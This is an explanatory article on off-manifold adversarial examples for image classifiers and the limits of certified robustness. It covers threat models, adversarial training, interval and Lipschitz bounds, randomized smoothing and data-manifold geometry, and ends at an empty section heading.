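# Off-manifold adversarial examples and the limits of certified robustness

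## What are off-manifold adversarial examples and robustness certificates?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. Most research concerns neural networks that label images, where the alteration is often too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two independent groups, Biggio and colleagues, and Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term. An off-manifold adversarial example no longer belongs to the set of natural inputs for the task. One example is a photograph of a cat with an added faint pattern that no camera would record.

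Defences against adversarial examples are either empirical or certified. Researchers measure the strength of an empirical defence by attacking it and counting how often the attack succeeds. A certified defence provides a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter the predicted class. Both are trained on a finite set of examples, and the proofs do not establish how much protection remains for inputs unlike those examples.

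### Threat models and norms

A proof about small changes needs an exact definition of "small". This comes from the threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences, describes the usual threat model. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may add any perturbation δ to the input x as long as the size of δ stays within a limit ε. Two measures of size matter here. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

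MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, whose values are scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. Flipping one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. An ℓ∞ threat model with ε = 0.1 therefore allows the faint change across the whole image but excludes the flipped pixel, while an ℓ2 threat model with ε = 1 does the opposite. For this reason, a robustness claim means little unless it specifies both the norm and ε.

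### Adversarial training

The best-known empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right label for the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the procedure as a min-max problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, write it over the training set:

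min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈X [ max over δ ∈ S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, X is the training set, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Mądry and colleagues state the ideal goal as an average over the true data distribution, but that distribution is unknown, so in practice the average is over the training examples.

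The inner maximum also can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random allowed point, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns to the nearest allowed point if it has left the allowed region, and repeats. The final losses clustered closely across 100,000 restarts, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

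A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with an image of an eight and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's label, but exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that the network labelled as a two. As Brau and colleagues point out, an attack that falls short of the true maximum gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimises a number that may be well below the worst-case loss itself. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound.

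### Bounds propagated through the network

A network computes a score for each class and predicts the highest-scoring one. To certify a prediction y, one finds the minimum, over all allowed changes to the input, of y's score minus another class's score. If this minimum is positive for every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction. Computing it exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that replace negative values with zero, so exact methods work only on small networks. Most certified defences instead compute a provable lower bound on the minimum. A bound that is positive for every other class certifies the prediction, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

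Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues study, is the simplest way to get such a number. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weight matrix W and offset b sends the midpoints μ to Wμ + b and the half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on both ends of each interval. For example, suppose a unit has weights 1 and −2, zero offset, and inputs 0.5 and 0.2, with ε = 0.1. The midpoint of its output is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the half-width is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the output lies between −0.2 and 0.4 before the ReLU and between 0 and 0.4 after it. The prediction is certified if, at the last layer, the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

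The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Its weakness is that it treats every unit as if it could reach its extreme value independently, although there may be no single perturbation that pushes them all there at once.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep more of the network's structure. They leave the linear layers exact and loosen only the ReLUs. Suppose the input ẑ to a ReLU lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. The true output z follows a bent line. Wong and Kolter allow any z in the triangle that encloses it:

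z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

The set of possible final scores then expands to a convex set that contains everything the real network could produce. Finding the worst point in that set is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently, but solving one for each image and each rival class would still take too long. Wong and Kolter therefore use the dual problem, where any admissible solution gives a valid bound, even if it isn't optimal. They get such a solution from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, and compute l and u for each layer in the same way, starting from the input.

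The bound can also serve as a training loss. Write J(x) for the list of guaranteed lower bounds on the gaps between the correct class and each of the others. Putting −J(x) into the loss in place of the ordinary scores yields a value at least as large as the worst-case loss at x, and Wong and Kolter minimise the sum of these values over the N training images. Gowal and colleagues do the same with interval bounds. Their loss for each image is

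κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, z holds the ordinary scores, and ẑ(ε) holds the worst-case scores: the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for the rest. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0. The developers then lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target, because training is unstable without the gradual start.

Whether a certificate is useful depends largely on whether the network was trained on the bound. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the ordinary network that Wong and Kolter tested misclassified 1.07% of unaltered test images and 81.68% under PGD, and the proven ceiling on its error was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The network they trained on the bound misclassified 1.80% of unaltered images and 4.11% under PGD, with a proven ceiling of 5.82%. Training also makes the bounds tighter. For the interval-trained networks of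 Gowal and colleagues, the crude intervals gave a ceiling of 8.21% at ε = 0.3, against 8.05% from a solver that needs far more computation.

Interval bounds are still widely used. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), they are central to all the leading certified training methods of this family. Recent schemes combine adversarial training with relaxation bounds and are used mainly for ℓ∞ threat models, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

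### Lipschitz bounds

For the ℓ2 norm there is a shorter route. A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input: ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. Let F be the network's vector of scores, and let the margin at x be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

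R = margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, R is about 0.35. Once L is available, a certificate costs a single forward pass.

The difficulty is finding a tight bound on L. One can multiply the constants of the individual layers, where a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. But the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most, so the product can be far too large. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their own bound was about 40 times the estimated true constant. They therefore use the bound in training, adding √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class before computing the loss. The network then reaches a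 low loss only where its margin is wide enough to certify a radius c.

Other developers build the network from layers whose constant is 1 by construction, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve a vector's length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Randomized smoothing

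Both routes so far require the prover to reason about the inside of the network. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a new classifier g. To label x, one adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats. The output of g is the class that f returns most often. If the top class has probability pA and the runner-up pB, then g returns the same class at every point within ℓ2 distance

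R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose σ = 0.5, and f assigns 90% of the noisy copies to one class and 10% to another. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change of that size could alter one pixel by about 163 levels, or a hundred pixels by about 16 levels each.

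Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the most fragile classifier that fits the vote. With two classes, that classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation δ. Moving x by δ towards the boundary lowers the top class's share of the vote from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/0.5), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below 0.64. For any other classifier with the same 90% vote, the top class keeps at least that share. The result therefore assumes nothing about f, and proving a larger radius would require knowing more about f than the vote.

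In practice, one estimates pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for pA, and they set pB = 1 − pA. If the limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The chance that it issues a false certificate is at most 0.1%. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Sampling also limits the certified radius to roughly 4σ, even when the classifier assigns every noisy copy to the same class.

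The radius R at an input is called its certified radius. The standard score for a whole classifier is its certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, choosing the best σ for each. More noise certifies larger radii but obscures the image, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks now give the best certified results for ℓ2 perturbations.

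### The data manifold and the two senses of "off"

An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural inputs lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, because real digits vary in comparatively few ways, such as slant and stroke thickness. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models the data manifold as a union of surfaces, one for each class. If the manifold has dimension k and the input space has dimension d, the codimension is d − k. As an illustration, if digits varied in only twelve independent ways, the codimension would be 772, and 772 independent directions would lead off the manifold at every natural image.

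Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define adversarial examples using a tube that contains every point within distance ε of the data manifold. An adversarial example is a point in the tube around one class that the classifier assigns to another. The tube has the full dimension d of the input space, however low the manifold's dimension, so a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube. Off-manifold adversarial examples are the misclassified points in the tube that do not lie on the manifold.

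A natural image can lie on the data manifold and still be unlike anything in the training set. Zhang and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for regions of such images that people can recognise and the network classifies correctly, but where small perturbations easily fool it. A digit drawn in slightly paler ink than any in the training set might fall in one. The pale digit is a valid input and not itself an adversarial example, but an attacker needs to change it only slightly to fool the network, and that change may well move it off the manifold.

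The literature often blurs the distinction between blind spots and off-manifold examples. Zhang and colleagues place blind spots on the true data manifold, but elsewhere describe the same altered images as having moved slightly out of the "manifold of training images". A finite set of images is not a manifold, and these inputs have instead left the region that the training images cover. Zhang and colleagues' measure, an input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set, does not separate the two cases either, because a meaningless pattern could score as far away as a rare but genuine photograph. The distinction matters because adding more varied natural images to the training set can fill a blind spot but cannot supply any off-manifold points.

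Certified defences have to deal with both on-manifold and off-manifold points. For randomised smoothing, Cohen and colleagues note that the distributions of natural images and their noisy copies hardly overlap when the noise level σ is moderately high. Almost all the votes used to certify a natural image are therefore the base classifier's labels for off-manifold points, and there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained only on clean images to label those points well. They therefore add noise to the images during training.

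### Where a certificate holds and where training enlarges it

None of the proofs above uses the training set. One can compute a certificate at any input, including a test image, an image in a blind spot or pure static, and it is true there (for smoothing, up to a small chance of sampling error). The certified radius, however, depends on the training set. Wong and Kolter's training loss is a sum over training images, Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their method as maximising the number of training points with a certified radius above c, and smoothing adds noise to training images. Each procedure pushes the decision boundary away from the training inputs, and it protects other inputs only as far as the network generalises.

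Zhang and colleagues say that certified defences guarantee robustness on the training examples, and that a meaningful guarantee for unseen ones is hard to obtain. Anyone can still certify an unseen image once they have it, but training gives no assurance beforehand that its certified radius will be large enough to be useful. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the radius will be large enough, but only for inputs that resemble the test set. The estimate no longer applies under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from the training data.

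Two failures follow, and the smoothing example shows both. At an image close to the training data, 90% of the noisy copies went to the right class and the certified radius was 0.64. If the right class wins by only 55% to 45% at a valid but unfamiliar image, the radius drops to 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.06, and a slightly closer vote would make the procedure abstain. The label is correct and the proof is sound, but the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. The user can at least see this failure from the small radius.

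Now suppose that the network mistakes an unfamiliar seven for a one on 90% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is again 0.64, and the certificate is still true because no smaller change will alter the answer "one". Wong and Kolter acknowledge that a certified prediction may be wrong, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that a classifier with the same output for every input would be certified everywhere. Brau and colleagues write that the model would need access to the true label at the moment of use to certify correctness. The mistaken seven lowers the certified accuracy on a labelled test set, but in use there is no label to compare with, and the radius of 0.64 looks the same as one attached to a correct answer.

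## Why do small changes that leave the data manifold fool classifiers?

A network learns from training images how to separate the classes along the data manifold, but it learns almost nothing about the directions perpendicular to the manifold, called normal directions. The manifold's codimension is the number of independent normal directions.

A linear classifier shows how much harm this lack of guidance can do. Suppose that natural inputs vary only in their first coordinate, x₁, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that their other 772 coordinates are always zero. The classifier adds x₁ to half of each other coordinate and predicts the class from the sign of the total. It makes no mistakes on natural inputs, and no training example can expose the extra weights of one half, because they always multiply zeros. Each extra weight does little harm alone, but an attacker can change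 all 772 coordinates at once. Together, the extra weights reduce each natural input's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary from 1 to 1/√(1 + 772 × 0.25) ≈ 0.07, and its ℓ∞ distance from 1 to 1/(1 + 772 × 0.5) ≈ 0.003.

Real images can be changed in many directions that leave the data manifold. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) used three methods to estimate how many dimensions natural images occupy locally. The estimates ranged from 13 to 38 for MNIST, out of 784, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, out of 3,072. Changes in the remaining directions can fool a classifier only if it is sensitive to them, and it is less obvious why training would produce that sensitivity.

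### The CIRCLES experiment

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a dataset, CIRCLES, that let them vary the codimension without changing the task. Its two classes are concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane, and the ideal boundary is at distance 1 from each. They sampled 1,000 random points on each circle and placed the plane in spaces of increasing dimension, setting every extra coordinate to zero. Then they trained ordinary networks and attacked them under the ℓ2 norm, using either a single step along the gradient or many small ones.

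Average robustness over 20 retrainings fell steadily as the codimension rose, and this held for two training algorithms. 1,000 points cover a circle densely, so a shortage of data along the manifold cannot explain the fall. Adversarial training did not remove the effect on PLANES, a companion dataset of two parallel planes.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, got nearly all of the same adversarial inputs right at every codimension. This is because moving an input a distance h out of the plane adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest point stays the closest. High codimension therefore gives an attacker an opportunity, but it does not make every classifier vulnerable. The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed these attacks against the networks. On MNIST,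 an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it.

They also measured the angle between each single-step perturbation and the normal space, the set of all normal directions at a point. The table lists their results alongside the share of random directions that would fall equally close to the normal space, calculated from the geometry.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
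|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The fall in robustness supports the codimension argument much better than these angles do. At codimension 100 and above, almost any direction is nearly normal to the manifold, so the attack could produce these angles without favouring normal directions. At low codimension, the straight line from one circle to the other is normal to both, so even an attack on an ideal classifier would produce perturbations in the normal space.

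### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation of how training produces a fragile decision boundary. Shamir and colleagues trained a network on clusters of red and blue points on a flat sheet in a three-dimensional box, where the sheet represents the natural images. The boundary lay almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

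They describe two phases of training. In the first, which is usually fast, the boundary moves to the data manifold and stays close to it, because each misclassified example pulls the boundary towards itself, mostly along normal directions. In the second, the boundary bends just enough to put each example on the correct side. These bends can be shallow dimples if the network's output changes steeply in the normal directions, and shallow dimples are easier to fit than sharp turns. Because the output changes so steeply, every image is also a short distance from the other class.

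Small experiments with a line of data in a plane and a plane of data in three dimensions showed both phases. The evidence from a deep network is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But the untrained network's boundary was already close to the images, so it could not move much closer in a clinging phase.

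Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. The exact manifold of natural images is unknown, so they estimated its local directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. This gave them 16 directions for MNIST, 128 for two classes of CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for two classes of ImageNet. PGD restricted to perpendicular directions fooled the classifiers with ℓ2 perturbations only 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted PGD needed. PGD restricted to the manifold's directions needed perturbations 3.6 times as large on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. The perturbations along the manifold often made visibly meaningful changes, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make a bird, while the perpendicular ones looked like faint noise.

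A network with no special weakness in normal directions would give similar ratios. If it were equally sensitive in all n input directions, an attack confined to k of them would have to go √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one, which is 7 times for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. The experiment therefore fits a simpler explanation, that networks are about equally sensitive to normal directions and directions along the manifold, and the normal directions have more effect in total because there are more of them. It does not establish that networks react more strongly to each normal direction than to each direction along the manifold.

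The estimated manifolds are also crude. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 from the original images, while the perpendicular attack needed a perturbation of only 0.305. The autoencoder may indicate the manifold's approximate direction, but it cannot locate the manifold precisely enough to show whether a particular adversarial example has left it.

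In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. The attacked copies of each image thicken the sheet of training data, so the boundary has to bend further to go around them. This makes the boundary farther away in directions perpendicular to the manifold, so attacks are more likely to move along the manifold instead. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks tend to look like the target class.

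A rival explanation is that adversarial perturbations contain real but fragile features of the target class. The best-known evidence for it is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which Shamir and colleagues restate with cats and guacamole. The experimenters first train a network normally, then perturb every cat image until the network classifies it as guacamole, and every guacamole image until the network classifies it as a cat. They then train a second network only on the perturbed images, each labeled with the class the first network assigned it, which looks wrong to a person. This second network still classifies many ordinary test images correctly, which is puzzling if the perturbations are meaningless.

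The dimpled boundary gives a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats, and the attack moves each cat down by 2ε. The second network learns to label the moved cats guacamole, so its boundary lies slightly above them, about where the first network had it. An unaltered cat is then on the cat side for both networks. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

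### Proofs for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that ordinary training can leave a network sensitive to normal directions. They assume that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace. Write d for the dimension of the input space and g for the codimension. The network has m hidden units and computes

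N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Training starts from random weights of the usual size and changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ.

The key observation is that each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace never changes. After training it is still the random vector it was at the start, with a length of about √(g/d). On natural inputs these leftover weights multiply zeros, as in the linear example, but they affect the output as soon as an input leaves the subspace. With high probability, the slope of N in the normal directions is at least

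√(a · g / 2d)

where a is the share of hidden units that are active at x. If half of the units are active and nearly all directions are normal, the slope is at least about 0.5.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the function may flatten out before it changes sign. A second theorem therefore constructs one. It gives a perturbation in a normal direction that flips the label and has ℓ2 length at most

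8√2 · |N(x)| · (1/b) · √(d/g)

where b is the share of hidden units that are active at x and push towards the opposite class. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, up to its sign, and only the required length varies. At least for the training points closest to the boundary, |N(x)| grows much more slowly with d than the length of a typical input does, so in very high dimensions the perturbation is relatively small.

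The second theorem guarantees little at the scale of real images. It requires g ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units for inputs the size of an MNIST image. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof, and the slope theorem has no such limit. The constants in the second theorem are also large. With b = 1/4 and |N(x)| = 1, the bound is about 45, while the Euclidean norm of an MNIST image is at most 28.

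Their experiments support the mechanism outside these conditions. They reduced MNIST images to 32 dimensions and trained a three-layer network with smaller initial weights in the first layer. Attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within it needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. Penalizing large weights has a similar effect because it shrinks the leftover weights at every training step. It is still unknown whether the theorems extend to curved manifolds.

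Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover initial weights are not the main cause, because training to convergence in Melamed and colleagues' setting would make the leftover part negligible beside the trained part and remove the weakness. In their own model, the weakness comes from the data. Each class consists of clusters, and each cluster is a copy of a low-dimensional signal in a larger space, shifted as a whole by a small random vector, with some noise added. A fully trained network learns the normal components of these shifts and noise. On natural inputs, the resulting weights only add constant offsets unrelated to the underlying signal, but an attacker can exploit them.

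Under these assumptions, the perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms as the gap between the input dimension and the signal's dimension grows. In the ℓ∞ norm, it tends to zero. The theorem implies that storing images at a needlessly high resolution makes classifiers easier to fool.

The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on two-class problems, and it requires bounded noise and nearly perpendicular cluster centres. The number of clusters must also be below about a tenth of the signal's dimension. Ten clusters, one for each digit, would need a signal of about 100 dimensions, well above the 13 to 38 estimated for MNIST. Like the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the proof identifies a mechanism that could operate in image classifiers but does not show that it does.

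### An attack on the directions that images barely use

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi tested a deep network on real images. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the training images vary along them. For CIFAR-10, the first 620 of 3,072 components account for 99% of the variance. They confined a PGD attack to the remaining components to justify a defence that discards low-variance components before classification.

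The confined attack needed perturbations roughly four times as large to succeed about as often as an ordinary ℓ∞ attack. It succeeded far more often than random noise of the same size, so noise alone does not explain the network's errors. A person could still easily recognise the images when the attack could change every pixel by up to 32 of its 255 levels. Networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, had the same weakness.

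The factor of four shows that an ordinary attack also gains much from the components along which images vary most. Restricting the attack to perpendicular directions made almost no difference in Shamir and colleagues' experiments, but Pfrommer and colleagues excluded 620 directions instead of 128, used the ℓ∞ norm, and added Gaussian noise to the training images. According to the dimpled manifold model, training with noise pushes the boundary away in the perpendicular directions, which would make the restricted attack harder.

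Moving an image in a low-variance direction does not necessarily take it off the manifold. A curved manifold need not fit inside a flat subspace, and rare but natural details may fall within the last 1% of the variance. The experiment shows that a deep network is vulnerable in directions where natural images vary little, but not that every successful perturbation took an image off the manifold.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

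Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded this by studying classifiers for two concentric 499-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space. Each sphere has codimension 1, so these examples cannot be caused by having many normal directions.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the training points covered the spheres too thinly. They sampled their own circles densely, and adversarial examples appeared even where the classifier made no mistakes on the manifold. The two experiments are opposite extremes, because a thousand points cover a circle well while no feasible number covers a 499-dimensional sphere. Natural images, with perhaps 10 to 40 local dimensions, fall between them, so both causes could contribute to adversarial examples in image classifiers.

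Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), as summarised by Shamir and colleagues, distinguish ordinary adversarial examples, which are off-manifold, from on-manifold ones, which are generalisation errors. These errors occur because the network has not learned the class well enough. On this view, a larger training set should reduce the on-manifold errors but not the off-manifold ones. On-manifold errors also differ from blind spots because the classifier misclassifies the valid input itself.

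A more awkward objection to the codimension account is that if surplus directions cause the weakness, removing them should make classifiers robust. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, point out that reducing images to their main principal components has not done this in practice. They suggest that some low-variance directions matter because the classes overlap in all the others.

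Haldar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes birds from these insects, although it varies much less numerically. Haldar and colleagues call such low-variance features "off-manifold", but changing a beak can produce another natural input. Their argument therefore concerns useful features that vary little, rather than directions absent from natural data.

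The fragility in this case comes from slow learning. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, and the curvature along a feature grows with that feature's variance. For example, if wing length has ten times the spread of the beak feature, the curvature differs by a factor of about 100, and the weight on the beak takes about 100 times as many steps to settle. Until then, the boundary can separate all the training examples and still run close to many of them. Haldar and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks when each class is spread uniformly over a high-dimensional box and the boxes overlap only in the high-variance directions.

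In their experiments, training for much longer greatly improved robustness without any adversarial examples in the training set. Second-order methods, which adjust the step to the curvature in each direction, also greatly improved it. We would not expect either result if the only problem were directions about which the data contain no information. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced the gains.

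How well this explanation applies to real images depends on how much class information the low-variance directions contain. On CIFAR-10, they seem to contain a little. When Pfrommer and colleagues kept only the first 450 principal components, their smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. A network trained on the full images may therefore gain some accuracy by using the remaining directions, though perhaps not enough to explain all of its sensitivity to them.

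The framework in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) can accommodate both causes. It assigns each natural input an "escape energy", the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that takes the input to the decision boundary. It separates the question of how much of the manifold has a low escape energy from whether a particular attack can find a path through the surrounding space to the boundary. A vulnerable input may be on the manifold even though the easiest path to the boundary leaves it. Determining how much each cause contributes in an image classifier would require measurements.

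### Tests from 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine the off-manifold space by studying, for each class, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, though it is quite different from the data manifold. To sample the perceptual manifold, they start from images of random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence in the class exceeds 90%.

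For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no measured robustness, the samples for each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The pattern was similar in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where the images strongly matched to "a photo of a bedroom" filled most of the input space, as did those matched to a string of gibberish.

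These numbers illustrate how much of the off-manifold space a network confidently assigns to each class, but they compare different kinds of sets. Any region that a continuous network classifies with more than 90% confidence technically has the full dimension of the input space. So does the set of images that people would call cats, since a cat photograph with faint noise still shows a cat. The figure of 10 describes only natural photographs, which are a much smaller set. The measure also depends on how widely the samples spread, and these samples started from noise.

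Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks of varying robustness. As they had predicted, networks with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, and other images were farther from those regions. Even the most robust networks had regions of far higher dimension than natural images. Such a correlation is expected under the codimension account, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause. Adversarial training could shrink the regions as a side effect of making the network robust.

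*GeoDetect* (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP uses to represent images. The embeddings of unaltered images vary mainly along certain directions. Adversarial images produced embeddings with more of their content in directions where unaltered images vary little, as expected if attacks push representations off a manifold. However, an unfamiliar kind of natural image might also have an unusual embedding, so this measurement does not show whether the adversarial images themselves are off the manifold in pixel space.

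## Why does robust training on a finite sample leave inputs uncovered?

Robust training, whether adversarial or certified, aims to keep the label constant in a ball around each training input. Once deployed, the classifier receives inputs that lie between the training points, and an attacker can push any of them off the data manifold. How well these inputs are protected depends on how far the guarantee around a training input extends and on how the network behaves beyond that distance.

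### How far a guarantee carries

Suppose that a training input x has certified radius r(x), and that a new input x′ lies at distance ‖x′ − x‖ from it. Take any point z within r(x) − ‖x′ − x‖ of x′. By the triangle inequality,

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r(x)

so the network gives z the same label as x. The new input therefore inherits a radius of at least r(x) − ‖x′ − x‖. If r(x) is 0.64, as in the earlier smoothing example, an input at distance 0.5 inherits a radius of 0.14, and an input at distance 0.7 inherits nothing. The inherited label is correct only if x′ really belongs to the same class as x.

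A new certificate at x′ can be much larger than the inherited one, and for Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing it is never smaller. As Brau and colleagues explain, the margin of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 falls by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the radius, which is the margin divided by √2, falls by at most 1. In randomized smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of each class's exact share of the vote is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, which gives the same limit.

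Image datasets are far too sparse for inherited radii to be of much use. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. It shrank at the rate expected of data with about 28 dimensions. At that rate, doubling the training set shortens the typical distance by only about 2.4%, and they estimate that reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Their estimate implies that a typical test image is almost 9 away from the nearest of the 50,000 real training images. The radius that researchers usually try to certify on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14, so test images other than near-duplicates inherit no radius from the training set.

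### How much of the tube the balls cover

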